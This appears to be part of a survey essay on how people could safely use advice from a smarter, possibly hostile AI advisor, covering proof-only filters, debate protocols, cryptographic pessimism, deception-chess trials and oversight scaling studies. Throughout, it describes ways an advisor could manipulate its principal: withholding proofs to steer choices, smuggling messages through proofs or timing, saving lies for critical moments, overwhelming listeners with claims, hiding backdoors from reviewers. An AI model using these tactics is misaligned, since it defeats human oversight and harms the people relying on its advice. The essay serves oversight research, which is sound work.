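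Christiano had once suggested training perhaps a million predictors, in the hope that at least one was faithful, and asking a real person whenever they disagreed. He and Yudkowsky both thought a millionfold overhead would be hopeless. Yudkowsky would have accepted about a twentyfold slowdown, while Christiano thought even tenfold was "almost totally doomed". By the time of the exchange, Christiano had largely given up on large collections of predictors.

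He agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said that his approach did not need it. He wanted both informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer inspects the model's reasoning, and methods to find the situations where the model was most likely to fail badly. The copies could then "mess up all over the place" without becoming dangerous. He wrote that he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that either one was impossible.

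This answers the objection only if the overseer really is smarter than the model it inspects. The overseer is itself a product of the previous stages, so one bad stage could disable the check meant to catch it. Christiano acknowledged that both parts depended on the induction having worked so far. He saw no reason yet for great pessimism and thought rival approaches would have to solve much the same problems.

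### Whether a proof can rule out harm

ARAD tries to avoid these difficulties with a proof that the principal can safely take a smarter advisor's advice. The reader who thought human values too complicated for such a proof suggested that their shortest description might be the human genome, which takes up nearly a gigabyte and would be much larger in any usable form. He knew of nobody who had proved the safety of anything that complicated.

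Wyeth's guarantee avoids this problem because it holds in expectation for any principal, judged by her own values. But a proof about real-world advice still requires modeling much besides values.

Suppose a water engineer's advisor recommends a new way of treating a town's drinking water. The theorem needs some account of what the treatment will do, though it doesn't need to specify how much she cares about taste compared with infection. The advisor might prove that every chemical stays within its legal limit in a model of the pipes. If the model leaves out some old lead pipes that the treated water will corrode, the water will poison people even though the proof is valid. Another reader made the general point that proving real-world advice harmless would take a mathematically perfect model of the world.

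The words "in expectation" require assumptions too. Suppose one town in 100 has lead pipes, and the treatment is worth 1 unit to an ordinary town but costs a town with lead pipes 20. For a town chosen at random, the expected gain is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79.

If the advisor knows where the lead pipes are and recommends the treatment only there, the engineer loses 20 every time she accepts. A sound theorem therefore has to account for what a hostile advisor might know and how it chooses what to say.

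The theorem must also specify whether "her own values" are those she had before or after reading the advice. The earlier values seem the safer standard, but using them might prevent her from learning something that would have changed her mind for good reasons.

Wyeth wrote that he wanted a mathematical model of which kinds of advice reliably help an agent pursue its goals, not a proof about everything that would follow from the advice. This more modest aim suits an advisor that does calculations for the engineer while she relies on her own knowledge of the town. She could still make every mistake she would have made alone, but the advisor would have few ways to cause new ones. If she asks it which treatment to choose, the model has to include more of the world, and the guarantee becomes harder to prove.

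### Whether people can recognise good help

Even with a sound protocol, the principal has to know what to ask for. John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts with a comedy sketch in which a client wants an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, and the client takes him to mean that it is possible in principle. Wentworth argues that people who outsource intellectual work they couldn't do themselves are usually in the client's position. They don't know which questions to ask and can't tell an expert from a charlatan. When the work goes wrong they often fail to notice, so they can't improve it by trial and error.

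Honest AI would not solve this. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague inspects the model's workings and finds that it was only predicting the text that usually follows such a question, with no attempt to deceive. Their boss trusts the answer, and nobody realises that it has nothing to do with whether the plan is any good.

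Jonathan Paulson, a commenter, replied that this "proves way too much", since most office work is delegated thinking and no single person could design an iPhone or a modern airliner. Wentworth answered that in most cases where delegation succeeds, the client could have done any part of the work, or is buying a standard product whose faults other experts would notice. In other cases, he said, the client only wants to keep up appearances. He suspected that Boeing's aircraft were far worse than they could be because nobody in charge understood all the parts. But the aircraft do fly, and an alignment method that worked despite being far from ideal would be a great success.

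Another commenter pointed out that anyone could see whether the Apollo astronauts had landed on the Moon, so President Kennedy could have offered a prize for it without understanding rockets. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because his era had no standard test of whether a medicine worked. The commenter concluded that people can hand over any achievable task if they can divide it into parts whose success they can check and offer a clear reward for each. The commenter agreed that nobody has such a check for alignment. Wentworth accepted most of this and added that people can get better at checking by studying the problem themselves, which is his main advice.

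In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his disagreement with Christiano to whether solutions are generally easy to check. His best guess is that Christiano thinks they are. If Wentworth agreed, he would expect delegation to work in general and would share most of Christiano's views.

A review of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* defends a limited version of the optimistic view. The reviewer argues that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, because otherwise someone who had solved alignment could not convince anybody else, and good ideas would have no advantage over bad ones. The reviewer thought that careful people could get some value from an AI's proposals if they moved one step at a time, reflected at length on each step, and had strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. A reckless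 company might follow a reckless plan from its own AI.

Recent evidence suggests that checking is manageable for some alignment research. In *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), AI systems developed methods to correct ten known alignment failures. The best methods greatly reduced the failures, and they worked on a test the systems had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, given up to eight hours each, did worse on the same tests. Giving the AI systems human ideas to start from did not improve their results. These results count against Wentworth's claim that the client's ignorance is the main obstacle, at least where a good test exists. But somebody first had to understand each failure well enough to write a test for it.

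Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, expects the greatest difficulty with research that resembles philosophy or predictions about the distant future. Experiments can't settle such questions quickly, and people have a worse record of answering them. A principal deciding whether a new protocol was safe against a much smarter advisor would often face such questions. Each successor should judge them better than the last, but it would also be judging the work of a more capable advisor.

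Most of these disagreements depend on a few questions of fact:

- Can a principal restrict a smarter advisor's messages enough to prevent it from misleading her, and still learn something useful?
- How much smarter can the advisor be before she can no longer check its work, and can developers measure the gap before she consults it?
- Do later stages correct the small errors of earlier ones, or make them worse?
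- Would a person's values still be good ones after many stages, which the researcher Wei Dai has questioned, and would it help to start with several people?

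## How far proofs and decision rules can make a smarter advisor's advice safe

Wyeth and Demski described two small gambles that show what an advice protocol would have to achieve. In both, the principal must decide whether to take a bet, and the advisor can do calculations that she cannot.

### Two gambles

The principal can take 6 dollars for certain, or she can gamble. The gamble uses a *one-way function*, a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is probably an example. Ten numbers are published, each the result of applying the function to a hidden number. Someone picks one of the ten at random, and she wins 10 dollars if the third binary digit of its hidden number is 1. She can't find any of the hidden numbers, so she gives each digit a 50% chance of being 1. To her the gamble is worth 5 dollars on average, so she takes the 6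 dollars.

She then gets an advisor that can reverse the function. She can check any hidden number it reveals by running the function forwards, so the advisor can withhold numbers but cannot lie about the ones it reveals. If it reveals seven hidden numbers and all seven win, the gamble is worth at least 7 dollars whatever the other three are, and she should accept.

If it reveals five winners, she can be sure only that the gamble is worth 5. She might reason that the other five are still coin flips, which gives

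0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 7.5.

But the advisor may have looked at all ten numbers and shown her only the winners. She would then see exactly five wins if the other five numbers lost, so she should keep the 6 dollars.

| Winners revealed | Guaranteed average | Average if the rest are coin flips | Safe choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.00 | $6.50 | Keep the 6 dollars |
| 5 | $5.00 | $7.50 | Keep the 6 dollars |
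| 7 | $7.00 | $8.50 | Gamble |

A principal who relied on the coin-flip estimate would accept after only three revealed wins. A hostile advisor could wait for gambles with three, four or five winning numbers, reveal three of them, and otherwise stay silent. On average, she would end up about a dollar worse off per gamble than if she had ignored the advisor. If she insists on seven revealed wins, no advisor can make her worse off, but she gains little. Seven or more numbers win in about 17% of gambles, so even an advisor that revealed everything would gain her only about 24 cents per gamble.

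Caution costs the principal more when the advisor is honest but could reverse only five of the numbers, because she then turns down a gamble that really is worth 7.50. The second example deals with this case. The first five numbers come from a function that is moderately hard to reverse, and the last five from one so hard that the principal is confident the advisor cannot reverse it. The advisor again reveals five winners. It can't be hiding bad news about the other five, because it doesn't know what they are, so she can again treat them as coin flips and should accept the gamble.

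Her confidence cannot rest on a proof that a function is one-way, because nobody has proved that any function is. Cryptographers rely instead on decades of failed attempts to reverse certain functions. Limiting the advisor's thinking time would not be enough, given Wyeth's later worry about the results a language model stores during training.

The answer changes again if the advisor also chose the gamble. It could pick five losing hidden numbers first and run the hard function forwards to get the published ones, which takes almost no time. The principal would see five proven winners and five numbers that looked random, and the gamble would be worth 5 dollars. Her calculation is sound only if the last five numbers came from a source that the advisor does not control. Letting the advisor pick one gamble out of a million that somebody else had drawn at random would do no harm, because it couldn't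 tell which had winners in the second half.

Ordinary advice rarely divides so cleanly. A broker who recommends an investment has usually picked it out of thousands, and the client does not know which of its features the broker examined before recommending it.

### Assuming the worst about what the advisor could have chosen

Wyeth and Demski call their rule *cryptographic pessimism*. The principal assumes the worst about any fact that the advisor could have selected, and uses ordinary probabilities for all other facts. Cipher designers similarly assume that an attacker will make the best use of everything it can compute, and they rely on it being unable to compute some things.

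The rule resembles infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced it as a way to make decisions when the real environment may lie outside every possibility an agent can consider. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs hypotheses that give a probability to everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the world blank. The agent assumes the worst about the blanks, then averages over its hypotheses in the usual way:

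value of an action = Σ (probability of hypothesis) × (worst average result that the hypothesis allows).

In the second gamble, one hypothesis is that the advisor cannot reverse the harder function, which makes the bet worth 7.50. Another is that it can, in which case the worst average is 5. If the principal gives the first hypothesis probability p, the bet is worth

7.5p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 2.5p,

which is more than 6 when p is above 40%. She is pessimistic only about what her hypotheses leave open, so she can still take reasonable risks. Wyeth suspected that infra-Bayesianism already contained something equivalent to cryptographic pessimism, and Kosoy suggested a related idea, but the ARAD proposal does not develop the connection. The rule also requires the principal to estimate what the advisor can compute, and she may get that estimate badly wrong.

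*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the principal cannot check anything the advisor tells her. It assumes that the advisor is honest with a known probability α and otherwise sends whatever message would hurt her most. How high α must be for the advice to help depends on the question. Suppose a food inspector has no idea whether a batch is contaminated. She would be right half the time by guessing and, in the worst case, with probability α by following the advisor, so following helps only if α is above one half. If she instead has to find the one contaminated tank among a hundred, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and even an advisor with a 5% chance of being honest is worth following, as long as all wrong answers are equally bad.

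Dworczak and Smolin prove that these are the two extreme cases of a general result. If information is useful to the principal at all, an advisor that is more likely to be honest than not will always help her. For yes-or-no questions, the probability that the advisor is honest must be at least that high, but with many possible answers, the required probability can be as low as one divided by the number of answers.

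They also describe the best rule for using such advice, which is to take moderate reports at face value and treat extreme ones as less extreme. The principal might, for example, accept any report that puts the chance of contamination between 20% and 80%, and read a report of 99% as 80%. This limits how far a dishonest advisor can push her. As α rises, she can generally accept a wider range. *Friend or Foe* (2025) finds a similar pattern for a designer who weighs the best case against the worst. As the worst case gets more weight, the best policy moves step by step from full trust to full distrust.

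ARAD aims to be safe even when the advisor is certain to be hostile, which means α is zero. If the principal had no way to check such an advisor's reports, she could do no better than ignore it. In the gambles, she can use its numbers because she can verify them. The decision rule protects her from harm but doesn't make the advisor reveal any numbers, so any benefit depends on training it to be forthcoming.

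She may also have to decide how firmly to commit to her rules. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) finds that a principal who fears a hostile informant can guarantee herself a better result by committing partially, following a fixed rule for most decisions and keeping her discretion for the rest. This gives some support to writing the protocol before the advice arrives, but it suggests that a completely rigid protocol may not be best.

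A harder limit applies to advice that a person can test only by acting on it. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) considers a player in a repeated game who receives advice that may be inaccurate and whose opponent adapts to past rounds. She wants a method that comes close to the best possible result when the advice is good and performs acceptably when it is bad. The paper proves that no method does both for every game and every such opponent. In some games, her best way to check the advice is to play as she would have without it, and by then the advice has lost much of its value.

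### Reducing the advice to a yes or a silence

In the most restricted form of ARAD, which the railway engineer used, the principal learns only whether a checker accepted a proof of a statement she chose.

Christiano examined this arrangement in an essay, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, long before he proposed iterated amplification. He imagined a brilliant genie that hates humanity, shut in a bottle behind a filter. A filter that let through every valid proof would be dangerous, because a proof can be correct and still contain a message that manipulates its reader. The filter should therefore report only success or failure, and always after exactly ten minutes, because the genie could otherwise send information through the timing of its reply.

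Christiano hoped to recover a complete proof from such reports. The owner asks one genie for a proof one digit long, a new genie for a proof two digits long, and so on until one succeeds. She then asks whether a proof of that length can begin with 0, and works out the remaining digits the same way. She gets the shortest proof, or the first in numerical order if there are several, so no genie chooses which proof she gets. This takes about two questions per digit. A more efficient version would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long.

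The method works only if each genie produces a proof whenever it can, and Christiano relied on the threat of destroying any genie that failed. Readers objected that the genies might coordinate without communicating, all failing on purpose until the only proof left to find was one that carried their message. Christiano came to agree that his argument had a gap, and added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". ARAD's basic version avoids this danger because the principal deletes the proof and never tries to reconstruct it.

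Even then, the advisor can influence what she believes by withholding a proof. If the checker is sound, any statement whose proof passes is true, but when the advisor gives no valid proof, the statement may be false, its proof may be too hard to find, or the advisor may not have wanted her to have one.

Suppose a building manager has eight control programs for her lifts and asks an advisor to prove that each one keeps the lift still while its doors are open. All eight do. She plans to install the first program on her list that receives a proof. The advisor prefers the sixth because it also opens an unprotected radio link, which her requirement does not mention. It withholds the first five proofs, so she installs the sixth program. Eight requests for proof can succeed or fail in 2⁸ = 256 patterns, and each pattern that would lead her to act differently gives the advisor another option.

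She can take away most of these options by deciding in advance how she will use the answers. She could write down all eight statements, commit to acting only if the advisor proves every one, and then pick a program at random. The advisor could then control whether she acts, but not which program she uses. If she instead wrote each statement after seeing the previous result, the advisor could steer her questions by withholding proofs. The drawback of requiring every proof is that she gets no program if an honest advisor fails to prove even one statement.

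In the discussion of ARAD, one reader thought that an advisor restricted in this way would find it quite difficult to harm anyone. Wyeth agreed, and added that it would have to be far smarter than people to use 100 such answers against them, if it could do so at all. A hundred answers carry about as much information as twelve characters of text. A second reader asked what humans should send if they wanted to bring down a hostile alien civilisation whose mathematics was a thousand years behind ours, and which ignored every message except valid proofs. One participant answered that the humans can choose which theorems to prove and the aliens read the proofs, whereas the restricted advisor can only fail to prove a statement that somebody else chose. The second reader agreed that this made a huge difference, but doubted that a society unwilling to pause AI development would accept such tight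 restrictions.

### Checking a claim by asking questions

An advisor would be more useful if the principal could test its claims even when nobody can write a complete proof of manageable length. Researchers in computational complexity have studied this problem since the 1980s, and Wyeth expected ARAD's first theorems to come from adapting their results.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines an *interactive proof* as a procedure in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The verifier should accept true statements and almost always reject false ones. Theorists often call the prover Merlin and the verifier Arthur. In a Merlin-Arthur proof, Merlin sends a single message and Arthur checks it using random choices. Other interactive proofs let them exchange many messages.

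For example, Merlin claims that two wines are different, but Arthur can't taste any difference. Arthur tosses a coin out of Merlin's sight to decide which wine to pour, then hands him the glass and asks which it is. If the wines differ, Merlin is right every time, but if they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Arthur can be almost certain that the wines differ. Merlin also can't slip in a message, because Arthur already knows the right answer to each question.

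The most famous result in the field, IP = PSPACE, is that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In principle, Arthur could therefore check the outcome of a calculation that would take him longer than the age of the universe to do himself.

The result is hard to apply to ordinary advice because the method needs a complete mathematical description of the calculation. Advice on a contract or a medical trial depends at many points on human judgement, which nobody has a program for. Theorists therefore represent human judgement as an *oracle*, something that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that no interactive proof with a single prover can cover every calculation that consults an oracle. If the conclusion depends on a thousand judgements and a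 mistake in any one of them would reverse it, the verifier has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues found two exceptions. One is a robust calculation, whose result stays the same if a small share of the judgements are wrong. Suppose at least one judgement in a hundred would have to be false to change the result. Then, if the result is wrong, a verifier who checks 300 judgements at random has a 95% chance of finding a false one. This holds whether there are ten thousand judgements or ten million. Their full procedure is more complicated, because the prover must also show that it asked the right questions. The other exception requires the oracle to have a special algebraic structure. Engineers can convert a database into that form, but nobody knows how to do the same for human judgement.

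### Setting a second advisor against the first

Debate deals with the same difficulty by adding another prover. When Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, they proved that two competing provers can settle any problem in PSPACE, even when the calculation consults an oracle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a large piece of software. One model writes the software, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that depends on a software library. Eventually they disagree about which version of the library is installed, which a human judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

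The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest one can always find the faulty step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) was the first attempt to allow for the limited computing power of real models. In its method, an honest debater needs little more effort than it would take to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the calculation is. For example, a person could help to train a model that writes contracts by judging a few sentences from each, even if the contracts became ten times longer. The method also works when human judgements vary at random.

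This efficiency comes from making the first debater write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so that its opponent has a complete record to search for mistakes. In the software example, the first model would have to document how and why every piece of the program works. The method cannot handle arguments too large for anyone to write out in full, and the principal most needs a smarter advisor for those arguments.

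Debates that explore only part of an argument have a different problem. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many pieces so that neither side can tell which piece is false. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it appeared in experiments with people before theorists formalized it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. The number 8,633 is not prime, because it equals 89 × 97. A debater who claims it is prime might divide the smaller numbers into ranges and say that no range contains a factor. Her opponent can refute her by finding 89. If the number has 600 digits, he can still run a quick test that shows it is not prime, but the test doesn't produce the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. Both debaters then know that one of her claims is false, but neither knows which. If he picks one of ten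 ranges at random, she divides it into ten more, and they continue for six rounds, he will reach the false claim about once in a million debates.

In this example, the judge could run the test himself. In a dispute about economic policy, he would have no such test and could not tell a sound argument with difficult parts from a false one designed to look the same.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, divides her claim into pieces, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each piece is true. He doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a piece and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. She earns a reward if she is right and loses if she is wrong. Intermediate rounds compare Bob's new estimates with his earlier ones, and the last round compares them with a human judgement.

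If Alice has hidden one false piece among ten and cannot find it herself, Bob can say that each piece has a 90% chance of being true. Alice may pick one at random and say that his figure is too low. Nine times in ten the piece is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0,

so hiding the flaw from herself earns her nothing.

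An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to all the pieces she puts forward and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's probabilities cannot change the conclusion much. If she has only unstable arguments for a true claim, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol cannot distinguish her arguments from false ones with the same structure. Bob's protection against a dishonest Alice does not depend on stability.

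That protection holds only on average over many questions, so Alice could still get away with a few lies, and a hostile advisor would save them for the questions that mattered most. The bound on Bob's effort contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of pieces, which is 512 for three pieces and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It builds him with a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the true answers at every step, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. A principal who relies on a proof about her protocol also has to worry about mistakes in the proof. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability was wrong. Three researchers found the mistake, corrected it and became co-authors.

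### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), removes several of these limits. Alice again divides her claim into pieces, but she also has to state which pieces are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the pieces, she loses. Otherwise he picks one piece at random for the next round.

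Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim in social science if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Without knowing anything about the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have a better than one in four chance of finding a lie. But if Alice says exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single lie is enough to change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it may be only one in 50.

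Li and colleagues extend this to any rule for combining the pieces. Bob gives each piece i a weight tᵢ, chosen so that every set of lies that could change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total that achieves this,

ρ = t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q,

measures how sensitive the argument is. If Bob picks piece i with probability tᵢ/ρ, he lands on a lie with probability at least 1/ρ. For Alice's 66 papers, each weight is 1/17 and ρ is about 4. For her 50 papers, each weight is 1 and ρ is 50. If the debate goes through d levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64, and about 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Checking every piece at the bottom would take 99³, or almost a million, human judgements.

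This guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. But Alice still has to know the answers to her own pieces. Everyone must agree beforehand on the rule for combining those answers, and a person must be able to see that the rule is correct. In the example, someone has to decide that a majority of papers settles the matter.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same argument while treating human judgement as a black box. Doing better would require some usable fact about how people judge, and the methods behind IP = PSPACE would more or less require a program that computes those judgements. An argument in which each of a thousand steps must be right has a ρ of 1,000, so debate is a poor way to check a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such arguments to automatic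 proof checkers and using debate where the evidence overlaps, as it often does in science and law.

### The person who reads the debate

Wyeth wrote in 2025 that he had read little about debate because he thought that letting a human read a debate between superintelligences was "an insane idea". He worries about how the text would affect its reader. The theorems treat the judge as an oracle who may be wrong but gives the same kind of answer whatever the debaters write. If a debater can write something that changes how the judge thinks, this assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Experiments with human and model judges have given some encouraging results, but none involved superintelligent debaters.

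The newer protocols partly answer his objection, because the judge decides only one small claim at the end and need not read the rest. But the debaters still write that claim, and a fifty-word statement can carry a few hundred bits of information, whereas ARAD's proof checker lets the advisor send only one bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list hidden information in such claims, and systematic errors in human judgement, among the problems they have not solved. A principal could reduce the risk by making the debaters choose from claims she had written herself, but this would rule out most of the arguments she had not thought of.

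### How much of a real decision the theorems cover

A town council might ask an advisor whether to replace its gas heating with heat pumps. It could write down what the control software must never do and ask for a proof that the software never does it. It could use a debate to find out whether most published studies show that the pumps work at −20°C, since a few bad studies would not change the answer. It could check that a proposed pipe layout met every limit on cost and pressure by running the calculation itself.

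The decision also depends on what gas will cost in twenty years, whether the installers will do careful work and how residents will feel about the noise. There is no generally accepted rule for combining such claims, and the council can check some of them only after it has paid for the pumps. If the recommendation needs twenty separate claims to be true, its ρ is 20, and under a limit of 4 Bob could reject it even if every claim were correct. The advisor may also have chosen heat pumps over dozens of other schemes for a reason the council never thought to ask about. Under cryptographic pessimism, the council would assume the worst about that reason and so reject almost every proposal it had not thought of itself.

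Wyeth and Demski hoped to use heuristic arguments to extend their guarantees to advice of this kind, but so far the theory covers little beyond proofs, calculations and claims with plenty of overlapping evidence. For the rest of its decision, the council would have to follow the advisor's reasoning and look for mistakes in it, which it can do only if the advisor is not too much smarter than its members.

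## How much smarter an advisor can be, and whether the gap can be measured

Wyeth believed he could safely take advice from an equal who thought 1.5 times as fast. That is a very small gap in game ratings. When Anthony, Tian and Barber doubled the simulations in their plain Hex search, it won 56% of games, a lead of about 42 Elo points. At that rate, thinking 1.5 times as fast would be worth about 25 points. This is only a rough guide, because extra time may help a person more than a Hex program. But experiments on advice from stronger parties usually involve gaps of several hundred points, and a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

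### Chess players and lying advisors

In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) describes a trial in which members of the forum LessWrong tested whether a weak player could use advice when some of the advisors were lying. Alex, the player, was rated roughly 800 to 900. His opponent was a chess program that Zane put at 1200 to 1300, so without advice Alex would have been expected to score about one point in every eleven games. Three advisors rated around 1500 to 1600 discussed the moves with him in a chat room, and two of them were secretly trying to make him lose.

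Alex won. He judged each suggested move on its merits and did not try to work out who was honest. He avoided risky positions even when the advisors strongly recommended them, and took agreement among all three as a good sign. He found judging moves much easier than thinking of them, and believed he played better than he would have alone. This supports Wyeth's premise that checking advice is easier than producing it.

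Alex was much worse at judging the advisors themselves. He thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer, a liar, was the honest one. Aphyer had given mostly good advice to build trust and planned to betray him later, but the program played so badly that the game ended first. Aphyer thought he could probably have ruined Alex's position with another 15 moves. One of his lies even helped Alex. When the honest advisor wanted to move the queen to an active square, Aphyer warned that it might get trapped there, though he didn't believe it. Alex took the warning seriously, and a chess engine later showed that it was correct. A far stronger advisor trying to mislead someone would rarely help them by accident.

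In the second game, the player, Max, was a beginner, and his three advisors were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Two were again lying. On move 22, with time running short, one of the liars suggested capturing a rook, while the honest advisor insisted it was a horrible blunder. Max captured the rook immediately, lost his queen on the next move and never recovered. Afterwards he said he was sure that the advisor who suggested the capture had been lying.

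The advisors could hardly discuss anything more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they had to argue from general principles. The honest advisor found it harder to justify his suggestions this way than by showing what would happen next. Zane worried that the liars' advantage had grown with the gap in skill, but he also blamed the short time limit and Max's confusion about chess notation, which had made him play the wrong move. One commenter thought the time limit and the confusion belonged in the test, because people who take advice on alignment will also run short of time and misread code. Another replied that a beginner who kept misreading notation would lose even with three honest advisors. A game with only honest advisors would have shown how much of the damage came from the lies, but Zane never organised more than these two games.

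*AI debate* (2023) describes a related test on single chess positions, in which the organiser wrote the arguments for both an honest and a deceptive advisor. A player rated about 1450 could ask them anything, and he questioned them at length. He also bluffed that he would ignore them both and play one of two moves of his own. He ended up about 75% confident in the deceptive advisor and followed its advice. A chess engine scored that move at −2, roughly the loss of two pawns, and the honest advisor's move at +2. It scored both of his own moves at 0, so the advice left him worse off than if he had received none, which is what ARAD's protocol is supposed to prevent.

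He concluded that he had been far too confident. He had set traps for the liar in lines of play he understood, but the lie was about a different line, which he never asked the honest advisor about. Even after checking the position with an engine and looking six moves ahead for each side, he could not see why his choice was losing.

A hostile advisor could do serious harm while lying only rarely. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a strong chess engine advised a weaker one on at most a few moves per game. One well-timed intervention raised the weaker engine's average score from 0.51 to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.822, gains of about 150 and 260 rating points. The study measured help, but it suggests that one or two lies at critical moments could do comparable harm. A principal who trusted an advisor because of its record might see dozens of good suggestions before a harmful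 one.

### Persuasion by sheer quantity

In chess, people can use an engine to check afterwards who was right. Political questions rarely have such a check, so listeners have to rely on what they hear. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

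The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours each on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved ratings by 6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

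Most of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Listeners were bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

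The results extended to behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These findings count against relying on care alone. If a person talks freely with an advisor that can write several times as much as she can, she may change her mind because of how many claims it makes. The findings also suggest that the advice protocol should limit how much the advisor may write and how quickly. Software could enforce this limit without anyone knowing how intelligent the advisor was. But the limit only reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of expert debaters, who still changed people's minds.

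The experiments are a harsh test of Wyeth's claim, because the participants had no protocol, no particular reason to be suspicious and little time to check anything. They also measured changes of opinion, which may have been improvements. Knowledge helped a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7 points among those who knew less. Time helped much more, as the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. A principal who waited before acting on advice might therefore be safer, though each stage would take longer.

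### Success rates at a known gap

These experiments show that stronger advisors can mislead people, but they don't show how the danger grows with the gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by having language models play games in which one model oversees and another tries to defeat the oversight. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which of two answers people prefer. They also gave each model two ratings for each game, G for its skill as the overseer and H for its skill as the opponent. The overseer's chance of winning is then

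P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

They expected each rating to follow the same pattern as general ability rises. Below some level, a model cannot play the game at all. Above it, the rating rises steadily until the model plays as well as the game allows, after which more ability makes no difference. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are.

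The table gives their estimates for an opponent 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find the one secret killer among the players | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge reads a debate and picks the side that is right | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
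| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | Both sides improve, the model hiding the flaw faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Monitors improve, the escaping AI hardly changes | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. Engels and colleagues add that success falls further against stronger opponents. For comparison, they cite an American aviation standard that requires a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour.

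Two details make the figures less discouraging for ARAD. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at writing a hidden flaw that worked, but once they had one, they were no better at getting it past the reviewer. In the debates, judges were right more often when they were stronger, and they were not fooled more often by stronger debaters. On one of the four question sets that Engels and colleagues used, however, neither the debater's nor the judge's ability made much difference. Earlier studies, which tested only a few models, had also found that hearing from a stronger model can make a judge more accurate.

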